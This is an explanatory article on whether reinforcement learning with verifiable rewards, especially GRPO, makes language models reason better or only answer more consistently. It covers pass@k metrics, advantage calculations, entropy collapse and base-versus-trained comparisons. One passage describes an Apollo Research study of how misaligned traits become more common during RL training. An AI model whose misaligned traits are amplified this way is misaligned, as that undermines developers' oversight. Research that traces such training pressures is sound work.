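# Whether Reinforcement Learning Makes Language Models Reason Better or Only Answer More Consistently

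## What is in dispute, and which measurements does it turn on?

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. For mathematics and programming, they now usually add a stage called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In this stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and the training makes responses that pass the check more likely. Researchers agree that models usually score higher on mathematics tests after RLVR.

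The disagreement is over what the model gains from reinforcement learning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, hold that current RLVR makes correct solutions more frequent but adds none that the model could not already write. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), by contrast, argues that the training builds new capabilities by joining simple steps the model could already do into long chains that were previously beyond it. The dispute dates to 2024, when tests of the mathematics model DeepSeekMath showed that reinforcement learning raised its accuracy under majority voting but did not change the share of problems it solved at least once in many attempts.

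### From probabilities to answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of some tens of thousands. Given the question and everything written so far, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The output at each step is this whole list of probabilities. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses, picking one token from the list is a separate decision with a rule of its own. The probability of a complete response y to a question x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

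P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and the same question can draw a different response each time.

The simplest way to pick tokens is sampling, which draws each token at random with the probability the model gives it. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle it gives the same response every time. Temperature (T) is a setting that changes the probabilities before sampling by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. If two tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 makes them about 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 makes them about 0.67 and 0.33. Responses therefore vary more at higher temperatures. Many evaluations also use top-p sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, keeping just enough of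 them to reach a combined probability such as 0.95.

On a mathematics problem, a model normally writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its final answer. A rollout is one complete sampled response, including both the steps and the answer. Many different rollouts can end in the same answer, so the probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the rollouts that lead to it. Greedy decoding follows a single path by picking the most probable token at each step, and it may not reach the most probable answer. The greedy response can also be rare among samples. If the top token had probability 0.9 at each of 100 steps, sampling would reproduce the greedy response about once in 38,000 tries.

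### The training in outline

Studies of RLVR compare a trained model with its base model, which is the model before that reinforcement learning. Some base models have only been pretrained on general text, while others have also been trained on long worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. Researchers have to specify which kind they use, because the dispute is about what the model could already do.

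During training, the model writes rollouts for a problem, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a reference answer; in programming, it runs the code against tests. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected reward. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), does this by scoring each rollout against the others for the same problem.

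Two features of this set-up contribute to the dispute. First, the expected reward of a single rollout is the model's average accuracy on the training problems. Training therefore directly aims to raise single-attempt accuracy, and a rise does not by itself show how it came about. Second, the model learns from rollouts it has written. A problem it never solves supplies no correct rollout to reinforce, which is the intuitive reason to doubt that the training could add anything new. The intuitive reply is that problems share steps, so practice on problems the model can solve may change what it writes on those it cannot.

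### Four ways to score repeated attempts

Pass@1 is the probability that a single sampled response is correct. Researchers estimate it by sampling n responses to a problem and dividing the number of correct ones, c, by n.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. For a problem with success probability p it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, it is tempting to put the observed rate c/n in its place, but Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, showed that this gives a biased estimate. They draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, and compute

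pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain no correct response. A very small case shows the difference. Suppose a model solves a problem exactly half the time, so that its true pass@2 is 0.75, and suppose an experimenter draws two samples. Both fail a quarter of the time, one succeeds half the time, and both succeed a quarter of the time. Putting the observed rate into 1 − (1 − p)² gives 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which averages 0.625. The formula with subsets gives 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.75, as it should.

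Pass@k can be far above pass@1. The model that Chen and colleagues tested solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100. They point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that already has the tests pick the best of the k samples. An automatic checker is such an oracle, but someone who needs one answer to an unsolved problem in mathematics usually doesn't have one.

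Maj@k, which needs no oracle, is the accuracy obtained by sampling k responses and submitting the most common final answer. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) compared this kind of voting with greedy decoding and found clear gains in arithmetic for all four models it tested. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, give the usual explanation, which is that there are many ways to get a problem wrong but typically very few ways to get it right, so correct responses agree with each other more often than incorrect ones do. They tested Minerva, a Google model with extra training on mathematical text. On a standard set of competition problems, the 62-billion-parameter version scored 27.6% with one greedy response, 43.4% with a vote over 256 samples, and 84.5% on pass@256, though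 some of that last figure came from faulty reasoning that happened to end in the right answer. Voting reached 97% of its eventual accuracy by 64 samples, while pass@k kept rising, because extra samples only improve a vote's estimate of the most common answer but give pass@k more chances to include a rare correct one.

Pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k sampled responses are correct. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced it because a shop needs the same request handled properly every time. For a problem with success probability p, pass^k equals p^k. If c of n samples are correct, the estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k). The best model solved more than 60% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%.

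*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Zeng et al., 2026) calls pass@1 "accuracy", pass@k "coverage" and pass^k "consistency". All three are averages over a set of problems, so they can hide differences between models. For example, one model might solve each problem in half of its attempts, while another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5. The first has a pass@8 of 0.996 and a pass^8 of 0.004, while the second has 0.5 on both. The first model therefore has wider coverage but is far less consistent, a difference that pass@1 does not show.

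### One problem, before and after

A model might answer a problem correctly 30% of the time, give one particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and spread the remaining 20% over many other wrong answers. The probability that at least one of eight attempts is correct is then 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94, so the problem is nearly solved as measured by coverage.

Voting still fails on a question where the model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time, and more votes make failure more likely. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) models the votes as draws from a multinomial distribution, which extends repeated coin tosses to more than two outcomes. As the number of draws grows, each answer's share of the votes settles at its probability, so the wrong answer beats the correct one. With 100 votes, the correct answer wins only about 1% of the time.

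Now suppose training raises the correct share to 60%. No wrong answer can have more than 40%, so voting over many samples succeeds almost every time. Pass@8 rises only from 0.94 to 0.999. Pass^8 rises about 250-fold, from 0.00007 to about 0.017, but is still tiny because all eight responses must be correct.

How much this training helps depends on how the user chooses an answer. A user who can check answers and sample eight of them gains almost nothing, while one who submits the most common answer goes from nearly always wrong to nearly always right. Voting succeeds when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong answer, even if its share is below one half. If the wrong answer with a 50% share had instead split into many errors of a few per cent each, with the correct share still at 30%, voting would have succeeded with no change in pass@1 or pass@8. A jump in maj@k is therefore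 a real gain for the user but weak evidence that the model can solve problems it could not solve before.

### Three explanations of a higher score

A rise in pass@1 can come about in at least three ways.

The model's output may have become more consistent. The base model already solved the problem in a fair share of its rollouts, as in the example just given, and training increased that share.

Reinforcement learning may have made the model more likely to produce solutions that the base model rarely wrote. For example, a method that appeared in one of every thousand rollouts might now appear in most of them.

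Or the model may now write solutions that the base model could not have produced within any feasible number of attempts.

Much of the literature uses "sharpening" for both of the first two, meaning that training moves probability towards responses the base model already produces, without adding new ones. Oh and colleagues' version of the sharpening hypothesis adds that training amplifies a few rewarded kinds of behaviour and suppresses the rest. If training does suppress the rest, the base model, given enough attempts, should sometimes solve problems that the trained model no longer solves.

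| Explanation | Pass@1 | Maj@k | Pass^k | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More consistent output | Rises | Rises where the correct answer overtakes the commonest wrong one | Rises | Rises at small k; little change or a fall at large k |
| Better access to rare solutions | Rises, perhaps slightly | Rises only if the rare solution becomes the commonest answer | Rises noticeably only if the solution becomes frequent | Rises until k is large enough for the base model to catch up |
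| Solutions out of feasible reach before | Rises, perhaps slightly | As for rare solutions | As for rare solutions | Rises, and the base model does not catch up at any k that anyone can run |

The first three columns do little to distinguish the rows. Suppose training raises the success rate on three problems to 60%, from starting rates of 30%, one in a thousand and one in a billion. After training, the three look identical on every measure, and they differ only in how the base model does when it gets many attempts. With 1,024 attempts, it almost certainly solves the first problem, while its chance of solving the second is 64% and the third about one in a million. This is why the argument depends so heavily on pass@k at large k. Yue and colleagues choose it over voting because a vote can discard a correct solution that the model produced.

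The first two explanations differ in degree, since no natural threshold separates a success rate of 30% from one of 0.1%. A single training run can also fit more than one row. It may make the model more reliable on one problem, bring another within reach and put a third out of reach, and averaging over the test set combines these effects into one curve.

### What "could not produce" can mean

The third explanation needs careful wording, because strictly speaking a language model could produce almost anything. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that the softmax never outputs an exact zero, so every finite response that the generation rules allow has some positive probability, including every correct proof short enough to fit. Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomically large k, even tokens drawn uniformly at random would hit on a correct solution. With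 a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, random drawing would produce one particular 100-token solution about once in 10⁴⁷⁰ attempts.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once under unlimited resampling. It counts an expansion only where the trained model solves a problem that the base model would fail at any sampling budget, which separates expansion from a gain in efficiency. But a model that samples from its full distribution gives every token some probability, so every problem with a short enough solution is inside the boundary before training. Top-p sampling can exclude some of these problems because it discards improbable tokens, but the boundary then depends on the experimenter's setting as well as on the model.

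The workable alternative is to use a numerical threshold. Wu and colleagues call a question accessible if the total probability of all correct responses, under stated decoding settings, exceeds a chosen value. In an experiment, the number of attempts acts as the threshold. A model that answers a question correctly with probability s will succeed at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, so the experiment will usually miss successes much rarer than one in n. A solution can therefore count as new at 100 attempts but not at 10,000.

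It also follows that a count of zero does not prove that the model can never solve a question. Wu and colleagues calculate that if a question has no success in 8,192 independent samples, one can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 0.037%, or about one in 2,700. A question that the model solves once in 100,000 attempts on average would show no success in 8,192 samples about 92% of the time. If training raised the success rate on such a question to 50%, users would get a solution that they could not, in practice, have got by sampling the base model repeatedly, even though the base model had a small chance of producing it.

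The word "bound" can also mislead. Yue and colleagues treat the base model's coverage as an upper bound on what the trained model can do. This bound summarizes what they observed with current training methods, so further experiments can support or undermine it. It is not a mathematical limit. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the general point that pass@k describes repeated sampling from the current model and neither predicts nor bounds what the model will do after more training.

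### Experiments that could separate them

The most direct test is to give the base model and the trained model the same problems and the same large number of attempts, and see whether their pass@k curves meet. The comparison should be made problem by problem, because if each model solves 60 problems out of 100, they may have solved the same 60, or each may have solved ten that the other missed. Wu and colleagues sort problems into those that both models solve (preservation), only the trained model solves (expansion), only the base model solves (shrinkage), and neither solves.

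Sampling settings matter in these comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature for one of their models was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied samples help when only one has to be right. Two models compared at the same temperature may both score below their best, and by different amounts, so a careful study varies the temperature for both.

Another approach leaves the base model's parameters unchanged and tries to match the trained model's results through better search. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, using decoding methods that range from plain sampling to tree search, each with a budget of up to 16 attempts. They choose the method of generating responses separately from the metric that scores them afterwards. Because some combination of method and budget will match any given score by luck if enough are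 tried, they also check whether the matches follow a simple rule as the budget grows. A good match would favour consistency or access over new solutions, but a failed match would be less informative, since a better search or a larger budget might still succeed.

Neither approach solves the problem that nobody knows everything a model saw in pretraining. Some researchers therefore build artificial tasks, where they control what the base model has learned. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), for example, uses a task based on grammar rules. In its hardest test problems, the ordinary rule-by-rule solution usually does not fit within the 256-token limit, so the model needs a shortcut to succeed. The experimenters sample the base model up to 1,024 times per problem to measure what it can already solve. They then inspect the trained model's written steps, because a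 shortcut may be a valid compressed procedure or an illegal move that happens to reach the right answer. Such tasks are far from ordinary mathematics, however, and a skill that emerges in a small artificial setting may not emerge in the same way in a model trained on much of the internet.

Checking the reasoning steps also matters outside artificial tasks. A checker that looks only at the final answer counts a lucky guess as correct, and a model will make more lucky guesses the more attempts it gets. This inflates pass@k at the large values of k on which the dispute depends.

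Researchers can also change the training and keep the test the same. If rewards that carry no information about correctness produced the same gain, learning from correct solutions could not have caused it, and the case for new skills would be much weaker.

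## How does a group-relative objective change what a model writes?

GRPO modifies an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), to use less memory. PPO trains a second network alongside the language model, typically of similar size, to predict how much reward a response will earn, and judges each response against that prediction. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced GRPO, explains that the second network takes up a lot of memory and is hard to train when only the last token of a response earns a reward. GRPO replaces the prediction with the average reward of several responses to the same question.

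### One update, step by step

1. The model writes a group of G rollouts for one question.
2. A checker gives each rollout a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
4. It divides each result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This gives the rollout's advantage, and every token in the rollout gets the same one.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable where they occurred, and tokens with a negative advantage less probable. A clipping rule limits how far one batch of rollouts can push any token.

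A single update normally covers many questions. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 rollouts of up to 1,024 tokens for each question, starting from a 7-billion-parameter model they had already fine-tuned on worked solutions. They scored the rollouts with a learned model, whereas RLVR would use a program. Accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

The quantity that training tries to raise is

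J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ { min( ρᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(ρᵢₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Aᵢ ) − β Dᵢₜ } ]

with these symbols:

- θ: the model's parameters.
- E: the average over questions and over the groups sampled for them.
- yᵢ and |yᵢ|: the i-th rollout in the group and its length in tokens. The sums run over the G rollouts and over the tokens t of each one.
- Aᵢ: the advantage, (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards), where Rᵢ is the reward of rollout i.
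- ρᵢₜ: the probability that the model now gives to token t of rollout i, divided by the probability it gave when it wrote the rollout.
- ε: a small number that sets the clipping range. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range from 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearer end of that range.
- Dᵢₜ: an estimate of how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model at that token.
- β: the weight of this penalty.

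If ε is 0.2, making a token in a correct rollout more probable stops raising the objective once the token is 1.2 times as probable as it was. Making a token in a wrong rollout less probable stops raising the objective once the ratio falls to 0.8. Taking the minimum of the two terms leaves the objective unclipped when a token's probability has moved the wrong way, for instance when a token from a wrong rollout has become more probable. Clipping matters only if the algorithm takes several steps on the same rollouts, because every ratio is 1 at the first step. Shao and colleagues took one step per batch, so clipping had no effect in their run.

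The penalty estimates the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If u is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the current model's, the estimate is D = u − log u − 1. D is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. A token with probability 0.4 in the reference model and 0.8 in the current one gives u = 0.5 and D of about 0.19. Shao and colleagues set β to 0.04.

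Many later runs leave the penalty out. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The penalty was useful when a learned model supplied the rewards, because such a model is accurate only on responses like those it was trained on. A rule-based checker doesn't have this weakness, and dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation the reference model needs.

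### The advantages in a group of eight

In a group of eight rollouts with two correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. With only one correct rollout, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the correct rollout gets +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38.

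The general form follows in a line. If a share p of the group is correct, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). A correct rollout therefore gets

(1−p) / √(p(1−p)) = √((1−p)/p)

and a wrong one gets

−p / √(p(1−p)) = −√(p/(1−p)).

| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
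| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the update is mostly a strong push towards the rare success on a hard question and away from the rare failure on an easy one.

The advantage depends only on the final answer, so every step in a rollout gets the same advantage. A faulty step gets +1.73 if the rollout still reaches the right answer, and nine sound steps get −0.58 if they are followed by a mistake that makes the answer wrong. These errors even out only over many groups, as steps that appear more often in correct rollouts than in wrong ones gain overall.

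### Groups that carry no information

If all eight rollouts are correct, or all eight are wrong, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. (The formula would then divide zero by zero, so software adds a tiny constant to the standard deviation.) The question contributes nothing to the update except through the KL penalty, if there is one.

Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, give the probability that a group is informative. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability s, it is

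1 − sᴳ − (1−s)ᴳ.

At s = 50% and G = 8, this is over 99%. At s = 1%, the chance that all eight rollouts fail is 0.99⁸, or 92%, and nearly all the remaining groups contain a single success. On average, the model needs about 13 groups to produce one correct rollout for such a question. If a training run includes the question ten times, there is a 45% chance that none of the rollouts is correct. Larger groups help, but even with 64 rollouts, 53% of groups would contain no success.

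The base model's success rate therefore determines which questions it can learn from directly. Liu and colleagues measured pass@8 for several base models on questions from the MATH training set before training. All the models produced enough correct rollouts to learn from. The Qwen2.5 models scored highest, above even the far larger DeepSeek-V3-Base. Liu and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why so many experiments on this kind of training use Qwen.

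A question that the model solves 99% of the time also yields no signal in 92% of groups. Successful training moves more questions into this state, so a growing share of the sampling is wasted.

### Two biases in the formula

The objective divides each rollout's contribution by its length. If two wrong rollouts both have an advantage of −0.58, and one is 200 tokens long while the other is 2,000, each token of the short one gets a push of −0.0029 and each token of the long one gets a tenth of that. Liu and colleagues call this a length bias. It favours long responses among wrong ones, because their penalty per token is weaker, and short responses among correct ones.

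DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base, wrote steadily longer responses during training. Liu and colleagues argue that the length bias may account for some of this growth, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. When they removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation, wrong responses stopped getting progressively longer and accuracy held up. They also found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote remarks such as "wait" and proposals to check its work. R1-Zero wrote more of these remarks, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate. Longer responses are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to reason in a new way.

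Liu and colleagues found the same bias in several popular open-source implementations of PPO, which also divide by length even though PPO's formula does not.

The other bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which is smallest when nearly all the answers in a group are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of eight with four correct answers, the division multiplies every advantage by 2. With one correct answer, it multiplies them by about 3, and in a group of 64 with one correct answer, by about 8. Questions that are very easy or very hard for the model therefore count for more than they would if training raised average accuracy. For very large groups, ignoring the length term, the update in effect raises the average of 2 arcsin(√s) instead of the average of s, where s is the model's success rate on a question.

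Whether this second effect is harmful depends on the aim of training. The model has little left to gain from the extra weight on nearly solved questions. But rare successes on hard questions get the same extra weight, and reinforcing those strongly is desirable if the aim is to widen coverage.

### What the penalised objective would produce in the ideal case

It helps to know where training would end up if it worked perfectly. Take one question, and suppose training could choose any distribution π over responses, with no limits from the network or from sampling. With the KL penalty, the aim is to maximise

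F(π) = Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sums run over all responses y, and π_ref is the reference model's distribution. Define a new distribution

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives R(y) = β log( π_opt(y) / π_ref(y) ) + β log Z. Putting this into F, the terms with π_ref cancel, which leaves

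F(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_opt(y) ).

The first term does not depend on π. The last sum is the KL divergence between π and π_opt, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal. The best distribution is therefore π_opt, the reference distribution with every response reweighted by exp(reward/β).

With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β). At β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, which would raise a success rate of one in a thousand to 96%. At β = 0.04 it is about 72 billion, which would raise a success rate of one in a billion to 99%. GRPO does not follow this formula exactly, because it rescales the rewards within each group, but the factors are so large that the penalty at these strengths hardly holds back rare solutions. In practice, rare solutions fail to become more common because the model never samples them.

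Under perfect reweighting, a response to which the reference model gives zero probability also keeps zero probability, whatever its reward. The probabilities of all correct responses grow by the same factor, so a method that made up a tenth of the correct responses before training still makes up a tenth afterwards. The success rate rises on every question where it was above 0 and below 1, and so does pass@k at every k. Perfect reweighting would therefore never reduce a model's coverage. When experiments find that a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model given many attempts, the cause must be a departure from this ideal.

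Without the penalty, the optimal distribution is no longer unique. Any distribution that always gives correct responses earns the maximum reward, including one that repeats the same solution every time. Which one the model approaches depends on its starting point and on the path training takes.

Reweighting also changes how often the model does things that don't help it answer correctly. Suppose a phrase appears in 60% of a model's correct rollouts and 30% of its wrong ones. If reweighting alone raises the success rate from 25% to 75%, the share of all rollouts containing the phrase rises from 37.5% to 52.5%, even if the phrase contributes nothing to the answers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait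 Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for quantifying the training pressures behind such changes, and reports tests that support it across different training pipelines. Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, is mainly interested in misaligned traits, since developers who knew which pressure was spreading one could address the cause. For reasoning, the framework is more relevant to why some habits spread than to whether training can produce a solution that was out of reach before.

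### Why entropy falls

The entropy of a distribution measures how spread out it is. It equals −Σ p log p, summed over the possible outcomes, and is zero when one outcome has all the probability. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of how this kind of training works, lists falling entropy among the recurring findings in the research. Some decline is expected, because a model right 95% of the time has less room to vary than one right 35% of the time. But gradient training tends to reduce variety more than the gain in accuracy requires.

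How strongly training reinforces or discourages a response depends on how often the model already writes it. Plyusov and colleagues show this in a simplified model, where each response is a single choice from a list and has its own score. When a choice is sampled, its score changes in proportion to its current probability times the difference between its reward and a baseline. The score of a common correct response therefore rises faster than that of a rare one, even though both earn the same reward.

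Suppose the model solves a question by one correct method 30% of the time and by another 5% of the time, and is wrong the other 65%. At the first step, the score of the common method rises six times as fast as that of the rare one. If training follows the exact average gradient in small steps until the model is right 95% of the time, the common method ends up at 92% and the rare one at 3%. The ideal reweighting would have given them 81% and 14%. Entropy, using natural logarithms, falls from 0.79 to 0.33 with this training, but would fall only to 0.59 with the ideal reweighting. The rare method becomes less likely, even though it is always correct and the example has no sampling error, because the common one grows so much faster.

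Sampling makes matters worse. A rare correct method gets no reinforcement from a group in which it does not appear, while the correct methods that do appear gain probability, partly at its expense. Plyusov and colleagues work out how often a group is informative but misses a particular kind of correct response. If the model is right with probability s, and writes the rare kind with probability τ, the chance is

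(1−τ)ᴳ − (s−τ)ᴳ − (1−s)ᴳ.

For s = 50% and τ = 1%, this comes to 49% with groups of 2, 92% with groups of 8, 72% with groups of 32 and 8% with groups of 256. Very small groups often do no damage because they provide no signal, and very large ones usually include the rare method. The risk is highest at the sizes in between, which are common because large groups take a lot of compute.

Plyusov and colleagues confirmed the pattern in a simulation with 128,000 possible responses, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct response rose at every group size. They also measured what share of the initial probability of correct responses belonged to responses that were at least as probable at the end as at the start. This share was lowest at intermediate group sizes. They caution that the range of harmful group sizes depends on the starting distribution, so the simulation can't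 show which group size is worst for a real language model.

Lower entropy also reduces what the model can learn next. As its rollouts on a question become more alike, more groups are entirely correct or entirely wrong and provide no training signal. If the model has settled on a wrong answer, it may never produce the correct rollout it would need to learn from.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that random rewards over a broad mix of prompts raised entropy and made the model worse.

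### Whether the base model's support is a limit

A model's support is the set of responses to which it gives more than zero probability. The reweighting formula never takes a model outside the support of its reference model. *The Invisible Leash?*, by Wu and colleagues, makes a related argument that does not need the KL penalty because it rests on sampling. A model in RLVR learns only from its own rollouts, so training never reinforces a solution to which the model gives zero probability. Because this holds after each update, the trained model stays within the base model's support for the whole run.

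A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so the argument applies in practice only if it replaces zero with a threshold below which solutions are too rare to appear during training. It is then no longer a proof, because a solution with a probability of one in a million may still appear in a large enough run, and a single success in a group of eight is reinforced as strongly as a group of that size allows.

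Experiments show that starting probability matters. Clay and colleagues trained models to produce one exact film quotation and rewarded them only when the whole quotation appeared. Qwen2-7B, which began by producing it about 3.5% of the time, made no progress for 40 steps and then learned it. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which began at about 0.5%, never learned it. At those starting rates, about 25% and 4% of groups of eight, respectively, would contain at least one success. Because the two models also differ in other ways, a cleaner comparison is between versions of one model that Clay and colleagues had fine-tuned to make the quotation more or less likely. Versions with a raised probability learned it quickly, while versions with a probability close to zero failed. This fits the practical form of the leash argument. It doesn't show a permanent barrier, since a model that succeeds once in 200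 attempts can already produce the quotation and might have learned it from more samples.

Clay and colleagues argue that the limit applies only when rewards are sparse, meaning that a response earns nothing unless it is completely right. They also tried rewards that gave partial credit. For the quotation, a response earned more the fewer edits it needed to match the target. For a competition problem, a second language model judged the steps and gave credit for any of five parts of the solution. They conclude that training with such rewards can teach a model behaviour that had negligible probability at the start. Partial credit works because the model can already write something slightly better than its usual response. Reinforcing that makes a still better response likely enough to sample, and the process repeats until the model reaches the target. However, designing such a reward requires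 knowing what counts as progress. Clay and colleagues could design an accurate one because they were working with one known quotation and one solved problem, while standard RLVR checks only the final answer.

A language model uses the same parameters for every question, so an update that makes a step more reliable on one problem can also make it more reliable on problems the model has never solved. This is the weakest point of the leash argument, which treats each response as if only its own reward could raise its probability.

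The effect could be very large. Suppose a problem takes 30 steps, and the base model gets each one right half the time. If the steps succeed independently, the model solves the problem with probability 0.5³⁰, or about one in a billion, and no feasible amount of sampling would find a solution. Now suppose that practice on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 90%. The success rate on the long problem becomes 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, although the model has never earned a reward on it. More than a quarter of groups of eight attempts would then contain a success, so the model could start to learn from the problem directly.

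The example assumes that steps succeed independently and that practice carries over in full, and either assumption may be wrong. A long problem may also need an idea that the base model almost never produces, and practice on shorter problems would not supply it. The gains that do carry over may come more from choosing better methods than from executing them better. In the controlled setting of *Select and Improve*, reinforcement learning taught the model to use different strategies from its pretraining data for different problems, and improvements to the strategies themselves sometimes contributed less to the gain than better selection did.

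## Do base models catch up when both are given many attempts?

An early sign that base models catch up appeared in the paper that introduced GRPO. Shao and colleagues compared DeepSeekMath before and after reinforcement learning on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, sampling at a temperature of 0.7. Training raised maj@k on both sets but not pass@k. They concluded that training had made the output distribution "more robust". In their view, the correct answer was already among the model's likely answers and training moved it to the top, apparently without improving the model's fundamental capabilities.

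That result comes from one model and two tests, and the training gave the model little chance to learn anything new. Shao and colleagues had already fine-tuned the model on 776,000 worked examples. They took the roughly 144,000 questions for reinforcement learning from the same collection, so the model had already been trained on their solutions. They suggested that this reuse and their plain top-p sampling might explain why only maj@k improved, and they planned to try unfamiliar questions and tree search.

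### A wider comparison

Yue and colleagues ran the comparison on many more models in 2025. For mathematics, they started from models that had only been pretrained. For programming and visual problems, they followed the usual practice of starting from models with some fine-tuning, so "base model" means something different in those rows.

| Area | Base models | State before reinforcement learning | Tests |
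|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters; Qwen2.5-Math-7B; Llama-3.1-8B | Pretrained only | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AMC23, AIME24 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Instruction-tuned; distilled from a stronger model | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Instruction-tuned | MathVista, MathVision |

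Most of the trained mathematics models came from a public project, SimpleRL-Zoo, which had applied GRPO to the training questions of GSM8K and MATH and rewarded only correct answers. Yue and colleagues gave both models in each pair the same prompt, with no worked examples, and sampled responses at a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per mathematics response. They drew 128 responses per problem on the larger tests and 1,024 on AMC23 and AIME24, two small sets of competition problems.

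With one attempt, the trained models did better. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models' scores rose faster and overtook theirs. On the Minerva problem set, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two trained models known for strong AIME24 results, began nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that test, but the base models still overtook them. Programming and visual problems showed the same pattern. The programming result matters because a program that passes every unit test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess.

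### How two curves can cross

Two problems are enough to produce a crossing. Suppose the base model solves the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.0005. The average over the two problems is then:

| Attempts (k) | Base model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
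| 32 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The base model overtakes the trained model at seven attempts. Training nearly tripled average accuracy because accuracy on the first problem rose so much, but it made solutions to the second problem 40 times rarer. Within 256 attempts, the base model almost always solves the second problem, while the trained model solves it only 12% of the time.

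In the last row, the trained model scores as well with 10,000 attempts as the base model did with 256. What counts as "lost" or gained therefore depends on the number of attempts.

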